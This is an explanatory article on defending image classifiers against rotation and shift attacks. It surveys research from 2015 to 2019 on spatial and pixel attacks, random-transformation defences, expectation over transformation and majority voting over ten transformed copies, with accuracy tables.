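# Voting over rotated and shifted copies of an image as a defence against spatial attacks

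## Rotations and shifts as attacks on image classifiers, 2015 to 2018

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a grid of pixel values and returns a label such as "horse" or "7". A classifier that does well on ordinary pictures may still return a wrong label when someone rotates a picture or shifts it a few pixels sideways. One defence rotates and shifts several copies of the incoming image, each by its own random amount, and runs the same network, called the base classifier, on every copy. It then takes a majority vote, returning the label that the most copies received. How much the vote can help depends on how the base classifier fails without it, and researchers worked out those failures mostly between 2015 and 2018.

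### Two threats, and what the attacker knows

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a machine-learning system err. In the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), using such an input against a deployed model is an evasion attack, and the altered input stays similar to the original by some measure of distance. The choice of measure matters a great deal for images.

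In a pixel attack, the attacker adds a small bounded change to the pixel values. The most common bound, written $\ell_\infty$, caps the change to any single pixel at a number $\epsilon$. In a spatial attack, the attacker moves the content of the image, here by a bounded rotation and shift. Sliding a picture by three pixels can change many of its pixel values by large amounts, so the result may far exceed the pixel attacker's bound even though a person sees the same object. A spatial attacker also has only three numbers to search over, one angle and two shifts, while a pixel attacker has 3,072 in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

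The attack range is the set of rotations and shifts the attacker can use, and it is part of the defender's claim. If the claim covers rotations up to 30 degrees, a wrong label at 60 degrees is useful to know about but does not refute it. Carlini and colleagues set this rule for attacks in general.

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly when an attacker alters each image by a stated method. Robust accuracy has to be reported with the attack method, because a weak attack gives a high figure, and accuracy under the worst possible attack can only be the same or lower.

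Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. Those with what NIST calls query access can submit inputs and receive predictions, either as labels alone or as confidence scores. Those with full access also have the network's parameters and can compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input raises the network's error fastest.

An adaptive attacker knows the whole defence and designs the attack against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds the condition that the attacker builds the attack after the defenders have fixed every detail. Carlini and colleagues give very little weight to tests without such an attacker, since people tuned the existing attacks against older defences. They let the defender keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and queries do not reveal it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each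 input qualify if the attacker knows their distribution. For a vote over random copies, the attacker therefore knows the range of rotations and shifts from which the defender draws, but not the draws themselves.

### Moving an image on a pixel grid

With the centre of the image at $(0,0)$, a rotation by the angle $\theta$ followed by a shift of $(\delta u, \delta v)$ pixels sends the pixel at $(u,v)$ to a new position $(u',v')$ with the coordinates

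$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v.$$

The new position rarely falls exactly on an output pixel, so software usually applies the map in reverse. For each output pixel, it computes the point in the original image that the pixel should come from. For example, suppose pixel centres have whole-number coordinates and the image is rotated by 30 degrees and then shifted by $(3,0)$. The output pixel at $(10,5)$ comes from the point $(8.56, 0.83)$, which lies between four original pixels.

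Bilinear interpolation fills the gap with a weighted average of those four values. If the point lies a fraction $a$ of the way from the left column to the right one, and a fraction $b$ of the way from the first row to the second, the new value is

$$(1-a)(1-b)\,I_{00} + a(1-b)\,I_{10} + (1-a)\,b\,I_{01} + ab\,I_{11},$$

where the first index of $I$ gives the column and the second the row. In the example $a = 0.56$ and $b = 0.83$, so the four pixels contribute about 7%, 10%, 36% and 47%. The averaging blurs the image slightly. It also makes the output change smoothly with the angle and the shift, so an attacker with full access can compute gradients with respect to those three numbers.

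Rotating or shifting an image leaves some output pixels without a value, because they come from points outside the original frame. Zero padding, the usual choice, makes these pixels black. Mirror padding fills them by reflecting the image at its border. On a canvas of fixed size, the rotation or shift also pushes part of the picture out of the frame at the opposite edge.

### The smallest transformation that changes the label

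In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) made an early systematic measurement of the smallest transformation that changes a classifier's label for each image. Rotations in degrees and shifts in pixels have no common unit, so they measured a transformation's size by how much it changes the image. They added up the small changes in pixel values along the shortest path of gradual transformations from the original to the altered version, then divided by the overall magnitude of the image. Their algorithm lays a grid over the transformation parameters, works outwards from the original image in order of distance, and stops at the first point where the label changes. A higher average distance means a more robust classifier.

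In Fawzi and Frossard's tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits 28 pixels square, accuracy on unaltered images was a poor guide to sturdiness under shifts. A small convolutional network erred on 0.7% of images and scored 1.7 for shifts, while a classifier built on a fixed bank of filters erred on 0.8% and scored 2.1. Scores were much lower on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. For images of average sturdiness or less, they found the altered version hardly distinguishable from the original by eye. Those alterations combined shift, rotation and a change of scale, and the network was weak, with a test error of 22.7%.

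Grid searches need more computation as the number of parameters grows. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the grid with a gradient search called ManiFool, which let them test well-known networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Small, sometimes imperceptible transformations changed the predicted labels there too. AlexNet, a network from 2012, classified one sorrel horse as a basset hound after a change too slight to notice.

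### Gradient steps, random draws and a grid

In *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2017) asked how many images fail within a fixed range of rotations and shifts, which a defender cannot learn from the distance to the nearest wrong label. The work went through several versions, and the final one, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2019), also introduced the majority vote and a training method to go with it. The attack could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by up to roughly 10% of its size, which was 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet images 299 pixels wide. A 30-degree tilt is obvious to a viewer, but the argument is that the object remains recognisable, so its correct label has not changed.

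They searched this range in three ways:

- The gradient attack starts from a random angle and shift and takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that raises the network's loss (its numerical measure of error) fastest. It needs full access.
- The worst-of-k attack draws k random transformations and keeps the one on which the network does worst. It needs only k queries, and the main experiments set k to 10.
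- The grid attack tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 points, until one produces a wrong label. Labels are all it needs from the network.

A grid search is practical for rotations and shifts because there are only three parameters to vary, but it would be infeasible over thousands of pixel values. It comes close enough to an exhaustive search that Engstrom and colleagues treat its result as the ground truth. A transformation between grid points could still cause a misclassification, so the grid figures are upper limits on worst-case accuracy.

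The table gives the accuracy of networks with standard training and no defence. The column for one random transformation involves no attacker.

| Data set | Clean | One random transformation | Gradient attack | Worst-of-10 attack | Grid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

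On all three data sets, trying ten random transformations lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did. A single random transformation lowered accuracy slightly more than the gradient attack on CIFAR-10 and equally on ImageNet, so on those two data sets an attacker with full access to the model gained nothing by using it to compute gradients. The results in the random column also matter outside security, because a badly held camera could cause the 32-point loss on CIFAR-10.

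Rotating and shifting images together lowered accuracy more than doing either alone. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 66% under a grid of shifts, 25% under a grid of rotations and 3% under the two combined. Shifts probably did less harm than rotations partly because standard CIFAR-10 training includes random shifts of up to 4 pixels but no rotations. When Engstrom and colleagues removed the shifts from training, accuracy under the grid of shifts fell from 66% to 46%.

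The MNIST figure is the least certain. In a short workshop version of the 2017 paper, Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues attacked a different MNIST network with a finer grid of one-pixel shifts and 100 angles, and its accuracy fell to 0.01%. The finer grid is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the workshop network was already more fragile, with 82% accuracy under one random transformation compared with 94% for the later network. All these figures are for convolutional networks of the period, such as a ResNet-50 with 76% clean accuracy on ImageNet, and newer models need to be tested separately.

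Engstrom and colleagues also tested networks trained to resist pixel attacks, and the results show why resistance to spatial attacks needs separate evidence. On CIFAR-10, such a network kept at least 45% accuracy under strong pixel attacks, but the spatial grid attack reduced it to 6%, barely above the ordinary network's 3%. On MNIST, the network trained against pixel attacks did worse under the grid attack than the ordinary one, at 1% against 26%. When an attacker combined a pixel change with a rotation and shift, the drops in accuracy roughly added up.

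### Why gradient steps fail

To see what had stopped the gradient attack, Engstrom and colleagues took a few random images from each data set and plotted the network's loss against the angle and the shift. The plots show a rugged surface with many local maxima, most of them low. A gradient search climbs to the nearest peak and stays there, even if the network still classifies the image correctly at that point and a much higher peak can be found a few degrees away. The MNIST plots have fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero and gives the search no direction.

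Earlier work had found that gradient steps in pixel space reliably reach points of high loss. Engstrom and colleagues conjectured that they are less reliable for rotations and shifts because these attacks have so few parameters. The intuition is that a search among thousands of directions will nearly always find one that still increases the loss, while a search among three often will not. They did not test this conjecture on its own.

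Gradients can still help with these attacks. On 1,000 MNIST images, with rotations and shifts allowed, ManiFool found label-changing transformations at an average distance of 1.40, against 1.33 for Fawzi and Frossard's grid search, and took 3.6 seconds per image instead of 23.9. Kanbak and colleagues adjusted the length of each step and carried over momentum from earlier steps, which helps a search get past small bumps. They also set an easier task. ManiFool can move as far as it needs to change the label, so ending 5% too far away matters little, whereas an attack confined to a fixed range fails if the nearest wrong label it can find lies just outside. The result shows that a better gradient search can do well on a small MNIST network, but not that the plain version works on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

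For 50 random ImageNet images, Engstrom and colleagues marked every angle at which the network gave a wrong label. These angles form separate patches, with correct labels in between. A network may be right at 10 degrees, wrong at 14 and right again at 20, so testing only the two ends of a range cannot establish whether it is right at the angles between them.

Most images are misclassified at only a few grid points, but a sizeable minority are misclassified at 20% or more. On MNIST, this minority includes about a tenth of the images that are correctly labelled before transformation. This explains much of the success of random guessing. If a share $p$ of the attack range causes an error, ten independent draws include at least one such transformation with probability $1-(1-p)^{10}$, which is 40% for $p = 0.05$ and 89% for $p = 0.2$. Images misclassified at only a few points mostly survive ten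 random draws but not a search of the full grid, which explains the gap between the last two columns of the table. A majority vote can work on these images because most of their random copies still receive the correct label.

### Lost content and filled edges

Another possible explanation for these failures is that rotating and shifting an image inside a fixed frame cuts off its corners and edges, removing part of the object. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues surrounded each image with a black border wide enough that no transformation in the range pushed any of the image out of the frame. They trained new networks on these "black canvas" images and repeated the attacks.

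The networks with a border still failed. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 91.8% on clean images to 6.6% under the grid attack, close to the original result. On ImageNet it fell from 73.6% to 15.4%, half the ordinary network's accuracy under attack. Missing content therefore cannot be the main cause. It is less clear why the ImageNet network became more fragile with a border. Most of the extra loss appears under shifts alone, where accuracy fell to 28%, compared with 60% without the border.

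The grid attack also succeeded without black fill. In an earlier run on CIFAR-10, it left the standard network at 8.1% accuracy with black fill (zero padding) and 5.4% with mirror padding. Using the same fill in training and testing mattered more than which fill was used. A network trained on random rotations and shifts with black fill kept 60% accuracy under the grid attack with black fill and 41% with mirrored edges, and a network trained on mirrored edges showed the reverse pattern. Alternating the two fills during training gave 57% and 53%. A defender who rotates copies of an image also has to fill their edges, and these results favour a fill that was used to train the base classifier.

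## Averaging over transformed copies before 2019: for accuracy, then against pixel attacks

Classifying several shifted copies of one image began as a way to raise accuracy on clean images. In 2017 researchers adapted it to resist pixel attacks, and others broke the adapted versions within months.

### Ten crops of one photograph

ImageNet networks of the early 2010s took a square input smaller than the photograph, so the photograph had to be cropped. Krizhevsky and colleagues, who built AlexNet in 2012, cropped five squares, from the four corners and the centre, and added a mirror image of each. They ran the network on all ten, averaged the class probabilities and returned the class with the highest average. This rule, probability averaging, is the main alternative to a majority vote. Two crops of the same photograph differ by a shift, so the network was already classifying shifted copies,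 but their positions were fixed in advance and the method was not designed to resist attacks.

Averaging raised accuracy by a few percentage points. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018), a simple classifier built on AlexNet features scored 38.2% on ImageNet with one crop and 41.0% with ten. The researchers published both figures in a correction because their original comparison was unfair to rival methods, which had used only the central crop.

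*Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* (2013) extends the average from ten predictions to 90 by adding crops at several scales and views, which cut the error rate from 39.1% to 37.1%. A procedure that picked predictions one at a time did almost as well with only ten, reaching 37.2%. For the network GoogLeNet, *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) reports that plain averaging beat taking the maximum over crops. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) cautions that the gain from using many crops may not justify the computation, because the network has to run again for each one. Averaging is still used, and the method in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) averages over six views of each image, four of them shifted diagonally by one pixel.

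### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, randomly transformed images before passing them to existing ImageNet networks, to defend against pixel attacks. Their defence resizes a 299-pixel image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a black canvas 331 pixels wide. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The network needs no retraining. The basic version runs it only once per image, on one random combination, so it does not average predictions.

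They tested the defence on 5,000 images that all their networks labelled correctly without it. The random layers cost between 0.7 and 2.7 points of clean accuracy on these images. Three of the pixel attacks they tried were:

- The fast gradient sign method takes a single step that changes each pixel by a set amount, up to 10 levels on a scale of 0 to 255.
- DeepFool takes many steps and looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
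- The Carlini–Wagner attack also takes many steps and weighs the size of the change against its effect on the label.

The table gives the accuracy of one network, Inception-v3, against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The last column comes from 500 of the images.

| Pixel attack | No defence | Defence, attacker unaware of it | Defence, attack built for one pattern | Defence, attack built for 21 patterns |
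|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The defence looked almost perfect against the two iterative attacks when the attacker prepared for at most one pattern. When the attacker prepared for 21 patterns at once, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the network on more than a third of the images, and the one-step attack left it no more accurate than it had been with no defence. Xie and colleagues did not try preparing for all 12,528 patterns, because they considered it "computationally impossible" and doubted that the search would converge.

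Their entry in a defence competition at NIPS 2017 came closer to the later vote. It averaged the predictions for 30 random patterns of each image, mirrored each pattern with probability one half, and used a network already trained to resist pixel attacks. The entry scored 0.924 and took second place among 107 teams, while the same kind of network without the random layers scored 0.773. The organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), lists the same ranking. The scores don't isolate the effect of averaging, because the entry added random patterns, mirroring and averaging together.

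### Random crops with averaged predictions

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared five ways of altering an image before classifying it. One was the ten-crop practice with random positions and much tighter crops. They cut 30 random squares from an image, enlarged each to full size and averaged the network's predictions. Each square was 90 pixels wide and the image 224, so a square covered only 16% of the image.

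Without any transformation, four pixel attacks succeeded against Guo and colleagues' ResNet-50 network on nearly all images. With the 30 crops, the network labelled 40% to 60% of the attacked images correctly, against an expected maximum of 76%. Cropping did better than the other four transformations. Guo and colleagues attributed part of that lead to training, since the network had learned from random crops but not from images altered in the other ways. Cropping also lowered accuracy on unattacked images, which was 65% in a later comparison.

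The attackers in these tests knew the network's parameters but not that the defender would transform the image. Guo and colleagues expected the defence to hold up against better-informed attackers too, because such an attacker must find one pixel change that works for the whole distribution of transformed images. That is harder than fooling the network on a single image, but Guo and colleagues did not measure how much harder.

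### Why a new alignment undid the attack

Both defences exploited the same weakness in the pixel attacks of the time. A perturbation (the pixel changes that the attacker adds) often stops working when the image moves slightly. Xie and colleagues showed this with one-pixel shifts. They enlarged images to 330 pixels and placed them on a 331-pixel canvas, which leaves only four positions. When they built the Carlini–Wagner attack for three of these positions, Inception-v3 was right 0.8% of the time at those three and 70.2% at the fourth. Enlarging an attacked image by one pixel raised accuracy even more, from 2.6% to 97.8%.

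The perturbation moves with the picture, so it stays in the same place on the object, but its alignment with the network's internal grid changes. A convolutional network typically combines pixels in small blocks and skips positions between blocks, so a shift of one pixel regroups them. Resizing also blends neighbouring pixels through interpolation, which smooths out fine patterns. A single gradient step fits its changes less closely to one grouping than an attack with many steps does, so more of its effect survives the move. In the padding test, the one-step attack left 34.5% accuracy at the known positions and 38.8% at the new one.

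The choice of attacks probably also made the defences look stronger than they were. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change leaves the image just past the boundary between two labels, where almost any disturbance can push it back.

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, found the same dependence on scale in networks that label every pixel of an image rather than the whole image. They scored these networks by intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. A pixel attack built at full resolution reduced the DeepLab v2 network to 15.5% of its clean score at full resolution, but only to 96.9% at half resolution. An attack built at half resolution did no measurable harm at full resolution. However, a single perturbation built for three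 resolutions cut the score to between 17% and 20% of its clean value at all three, so the protection depended on the attacker preparing for only one resolution.

### Expectation over transformation

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which searches for a perturbation that works on average over a distribution of transformations the image may go through. The method was meant to find pixel changes that would survive in the physical world, where the camera's angle and distance vary.

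Let $x$ be the original image, $x'$ the attacked one and $c$ the wrong label that the attacker wants. Let $T$ be the distribution from which someone or something draws a transformation $t$. The attacker looks for the $x'$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(c \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\,t(x))\big].$$

The first term is the average log-probability that the network gives to the wrong label after the transformation. The second is the average visible difference between the two transformed images, weighted by $\lambda$. An attacker with a fixed pixel bound can drop the second term and instead keep $x'$ within the bound.

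An average over thousands of patterns looks expensive to optimise, but the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, and a few random draws are enough to estimate it:

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(c \mid t(x'))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_{x'}\log P(c \mid t(x'))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_{x'}\log P(c \mid t_i(x')).$$

At each step the attacker draws $n$ new transformations, applies them to the current image and runs the network on the results. The attacker then backpropagates through the network and each transformation to get $n$ gradients with respect to the pixels of the untransformed image, averages them and changes the pixels accordingly.

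Suppose that brightening pixel A raises the wrong label's log-probability by 4 units at one alignment and lowers it by 2 at three others, while brightening pixel B raises it by 1 at all four. An attacker who considers only the first alignment relies mainly on pixel A. Averaged over the four alignments, brightening A lowers the log-probability by 0.5 and brightening B raises it by 1, so an attacker using EOT brightens B and slightly darkens A. The perturbation is therefore built from changes that help under most alignments.

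Athalye and colleagues tried this on 1,000 ImageNet images, with random changes of scale, rotation, shift, brightness and noise. They chose a wrong label at random for each image and tested the result under 1,000 new transformations. The network labelled the original images correctly in 70.0% of these tests and the attacked images correctly in 0.9%. It gave the attacked images the attacker's chosen label in 96.4%. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, and the network classified it as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. An attacker generally has to change the pixels more to survive a wider range of transformations, such as rotations, shifts and rescaling together rather than only rotations of up to 30 degrees.

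These experiments use EOT as a pixel attack. The attacker chooses the pixel changes, while the rotations and shifts come from the camera or the defender.

### The 2018 evaluation

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* applied EOT to both defences. It evaluated nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Such a defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients but does not remove the nearby images that the network mislabels. Random transformations obscure gradients because a gradient computed for one draw is a poor guide to the next. The attacker in these tests was adaptive and had full access to the network but not to the random draws.

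Against random resizing and padding, the evaluators allowed a change of at most 0.031 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 levels out of 256. This was less than the 10 levels in Xie and colleagues' most damaging test, which had left Inception-v3 at 32.8% accuracy. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%. It also produced the chosen wrong label for every image, even though the evaluators counted a success only if the network erred on all ten random draws. They attributed the difference to overfitting, because the earlier attack had fitted its perturbation to 21 fixed patterns, whereas EOT draws new patterns at each step.

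An attack counted as successful only if the network mislabelled all ten copies, so a majority vote over those copies would also have been wrong. The evaluators did not attack the competition entry, which averaged 30 predictions, but there is little reason to think it would have fared better. This is because EOT raises the average log-probability of the wrong label over the random draws, and probability averaging picks the label with the highest average probability over the same kind of draws.

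The evaluators also broke Guo and colleagues' transformations. The strongest had kept accuracy above 60% against an attacker unaware of the defence, but in the evaluation accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget Guo and colleagues had considered. The size of that budget is unclear, because the text gives a root-mean-square change of 0.05 and the summary table gives 0.005. The evaluators bypassed random cropping with EOT alone but reported no separate accuracy for it.

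Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, used EOT to attack random cropping on 100 ImageNet images. They also attacked a variant of Cao and Gong's 2017 defence. The original takes a majority vote over 10,000 copies of the image with random pixel noise, while the variant classifies only one noisy copy. Fully informed pixel attackers defeated both random cropping and the variant. For cropping, the attack needed about 20 to 50 steps, depending on the crop size, to raise the wrong label's average probability to 60%. Against a defence without randomness, it reached 80% in fewer than 20 steps.

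Sharad and colleagues suggested that the extra effort might protect a system whose attackers have little time. *Obfuscated Gradients* rejects this kind of argument, on the grounds that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. An attacker who can prepare an image in advance can easily run 50 steps. Not every attack on cropping has succeeded, though a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), EOT images remained effective under every transformation tested except cropping and rescaling.

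In Xie and colleagues' early tests with an attacker unaware of the defence, one gradient step reduced accuracy far more than either iterative attack. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as an attack with one, and *Obfuscated Gradients* lists the opposite result as a sign that the longer search has got stuck. The attacks did not share a pixel bound, so the comparison is imperfect, but it was a reason to try a stronger attack before trusting accuracies near 97%.

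### Random transformations that leave the image in place

Arnab and colleagues found that the problem extended beyond resizing and cropping. They put four other random transformations in front of the segmentation network: JPEG compression, blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey. None of these moves the content of the image. The table gives the network's score under an ordinary iterative pixel attack and under one that averages gradients over ten random draws. With no transformation, the network scored 15.5 under the ordinary attack.

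| Random transformation | Ordinary pixel attack | Pixel attack with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 47.7 | 19.7 |
| Blurring | 43.5 | 18.4 |
| Colour changes | 33.5 | 15.7 |
| Conversion to grey | 25.2 | 13.6 |

The averaged attack removed nearly all of the apparent protection with only ten draws per step. JPEG compression and blurring kept an advantage of about 3 or 4 points, and the other two kept almost none.

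The attacker does need to know roughly which transformation to expect. A perturbation built for JPEG compression left a score of 50.0 when the defender converted images to grey instead. One built for grey conversion worked well against all four transformations, with scores between 13.6 and 22.4. Hiding the type of transformation would thus have helped against some attackers but little against others, and Arnab and colleagues argued that a defence should not depend on such a secret anyway. Later researchers combined many more types of transformation, and their defences faced stronger pixel attacks.

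### Testing the average

All of these failures came from pixel attacks. The attacker did not choose a rotation or shift in any of the experiments, so the accuracies of 0% do not measure how well a vote resists a spatial attack. A spatial attacker can vary only three numbers, so they cannot build up thousands of small changes that work at most alignments.

A classifier that transforms its input at random may return different labels for the same image on different runs. An attack fitted to one transformation, or to a short fixed list of them, can fail merely because the next one is different, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. For both pixel and spatial attacks, an evaluator therefore has to aim the attack at the classifier's average behaviour over the defender's random transformations and count its successes on new transformations not used to build it.

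## Voting over ten random rotations and shifts, 2019

A classifier is often far more accurate under a random rotation and shift than under the worst one an attacker can find. The standard ImageNet network that Engstrom and colleagues tested was 63% accurate under random rotations and shifts and 31% accurate under the worst ones. They based the majority vote on this gap, and called both the vote and the training method they introduced with it simple baselines.

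### The procedure

The defender receives an image that an attacker may already have rotated and shifted, and takes four steps:

1. Draw ten transformations at random, each with an angle between −15 and 15 degrees and with horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 5% of the image size in either direction.
2. Apply each transformation to the incoming image, which gives ten copies.
3. Run the base classifier on every copy and note its label.
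4. Return the label that occurs most often.

A shift of 5% is about 1.4 pixels on MNIST, 1.6 on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. The sampling range is therefore about half as wide as the attack range. The vote does not include a prediction for the incoming image itself. The base classifier needs no retraining, but the defender has to run it ten times for each image.

The defender rotates the copies at random, without trying to estimate or undo the attacker's rotation. If an attacker has turned a picture of a horse by 24 degrees, the copies show the horse at angles between 9 and 39 degrees, averaging 24. About half the copies are closer to upright than the attacked image, and the rest are further away. The vote can only help if the base classifier is right for most of these angles.

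### What the vote measures

Let $x$ be the original image, $a$ the attacker's transformation, $S$ the sampling range and $f$ the base classifier. The chance that a random copy of the attacked image receives the label $y$ is

$$q_y(a) = \Pr_{t\sim S}\big[f(t(a(x))) = y\big].$$

The ten copies are drawn independently, so the share of votes for each label is a rough estimate of $q_y(a)$. To defeat the vote, an attacker usually needs more than one transformation that the base classifier gets wrong; the classifier must also be wrong on most of the transformations near it.

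The difference is easiest to see with rotation alone, where the sampling range covers 15 degrees on either side of the attacked angle, or 30 degrees in total. Suppose the base classifier calls the horse a deer at every angle from 20 to 28 degrees and is right everywhere else. An attacker who turns the picture by 24 degrees fools the base classifier, but those 8 degrees of error fill only 27% of the sampling range. If the errors instead run from 14 to 34 degrees, they fill 67% of the range, and most copies will be called a deer.

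With two possible labels, the correct one needs at least six of the ten votes to win outright. If each copy is right with probability $q$, the chance of this is

$$\Pr[\text{at least 6 correct}] = \sum_{j=6}^{10}\binom{10}{j}\,q^{j}(1-q)^{10-j}.$$

| Chance that one copy is right | Chance of at least six correct votes |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.8% |
| 0.8 | 97% |
| 0.7 | 85% |
| 0.6 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
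| 0.4 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 5% |

With the narrow arc, each copy has a 73% chance of being right, and the vote is right about 90% of the time. With the wide arc, these figures fall to 33% and about 8%. Voting therefore corrects errors that occupy a small part of the sampling range, but makes errors more likely when they occupy most of it. When each copy has a 60% chance of being right, voting over ten copies does little better than using one.

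When a data set has more than two classes, the misclassified copies may get different labels. If each copy is right with probability 0.4 and three wrong labels are equally likely otherwise, the correct label still wins outright 54% of the time, compared with 17% when all the misclassified copies get the same label. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ImageNet has a thousand, so the two-class figures understate how often the vote would succeed on them. The size of the gap depends on whether neighbouring bad angles produce the same wrong label, as they would if the classifier consistently mistook a tilted horse for a deer.

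The shifts also matter, because the copies vary in three parameters, the angle and the two shifts. A bad region that spans two thirds of each parameter's sampling range fills only $(2/3)^3$, or 30%, of the sampling volume. To fill half of it, the region must span 79% of each range. A region that is narrow in any one parameter therefore does little harm to the vote. But if the classifier mistakes the tilted horse for a deer wherever it stands in the frame, the shifts make no difference, and only the width of the range of bad angles matters.

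The vote can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. The base classifier may be correct at the input image's angle but wrong at most nearby angles, in which case the copies outvote the correct label. Whether the defence helps overall depends on how often the vote corrects errors and how often it introduces them, which depends on the base classifier.

These examples are illustrations. Engstrom and colleagues justified the vote by the gap between random and worst-case accuracy, then measured how many images the vote labelled correctly. They did not test the explanation, which would have meant measuring how much of the sampling range around each attacked image is misclassified.

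### Training on the worst of ten draws

The usual way to prepare a network for rotated images is to rotate and shift the training images at random. This teaches it to do well on a typical transformation, while the attacker looks for the worst one. Robust optimisation, an older field of mathematics, deals with this mismatch by minimising the worst-case loss in place of the average loss. For a network $f_w$ with parameters $w$, training images $x$ with correct labels $y$, an allowed range $A$ of transformations and a loss $L$, the aim is

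$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{t\in A} L\big(f_w(t(x)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is hard to compute. A full grid search for every training example would multiply the training time by almost the number of grid points, easily a factor of 100 or 1,000. Gradient steps would need less computation, but they get stuck on the same rugged loss surface that made the gradient attack fail.

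Engstrom and colleagues settled for an approximation called worst-of-10 training. Each time they train on an example, they draw ten random transformations of it, run the network on all ten and update the parameters using only the one with the highest loss. An ordinary update takes one forward pass, which runs the network on the image, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Worst-of-10 training takes ten forward passes and one backward pass. If the two kinds of pass take about the same time, each update takes eleven passes' worth of time instead of two, which matches their estimate that training takes roughly six times as long.

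On average, the worst of ten random draws has a higher loss than about 91% of the allowed range, so the search usually misses the single worst transformation. But training draws ten new transformations each time an image returns. MadryLab's page for its released code, *Adversarial rotations and translations for CIFAR10*, lists 80,000 training steps with 128 images each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each one comes up about 205 times, and worst-of-10 training tries about 2,000 transformations of it. A bad region covering 2% of the range would turn up among the ten draws in about 37 of those 205 times if it stayed in place. It would move somewhat as the network changes, but training would still encounter even rare errors repeatedly.

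Engstrom and colleagues conjectured that a more reliable search for the worst case would improve the results further. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports experiments that also trained on the worst of k random transformations. Raising k above ten improved performance only minimally, which gives some reason to expect little from more draws alone. Twenty draws would move the average from 91% of the range to 95%, but training would take nearly twice the computation. The conjecture could still hold for a search that finds the true worst case, since random draws approach it slowly.

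Kanbak and colleagues had fine-tuned networks on hard examples found with ManiFool, their gradient search. Engstrom and colleagues judged this less effective than worst-of-10 training and blamed the same obstacles that gradient searches face elsewhere in this problem. The comparison is loose because the two groups measured robustness differently.

### Results with and without the vote

The table gives the full results that Engstrom and colleagues reported for the vote. "Random" training applies one random transformation to each example, which is the same as worst-of-k training with k set to 1. The number of degrees is the largest rotation used in training. Training to 30 degrees also includes shifts of up to 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. Training to 40 degrees raises these limits to 4 and 32 pixels. The grid attack always uses rotations of up to 30 degrees and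 the smaller shifts.

| Data set | Training | Clean, no vote | Clean, vote | Grid attack, no vote | Grid attack, vote | Change under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.31% | 98.71% | 26.02% | 18.80% | −7.22 |
| MNIST | Random, 30° | 99.53% | 99.41% | 95.79% | 95.32% | −0.47 |
| MNIST | Random, 40° | 99.34% | 99.25% | 96.95% | 97.65% | +0.70 |
| MNIST | Worst-of-10, 30° | 99.48% | 99.40% | 97.32% | 96.95% | −0.37 |
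| MNIST | Worst-of-10, 40° | 99.42% | 99.41% | 97.88% | 98.47% | +0.59 |
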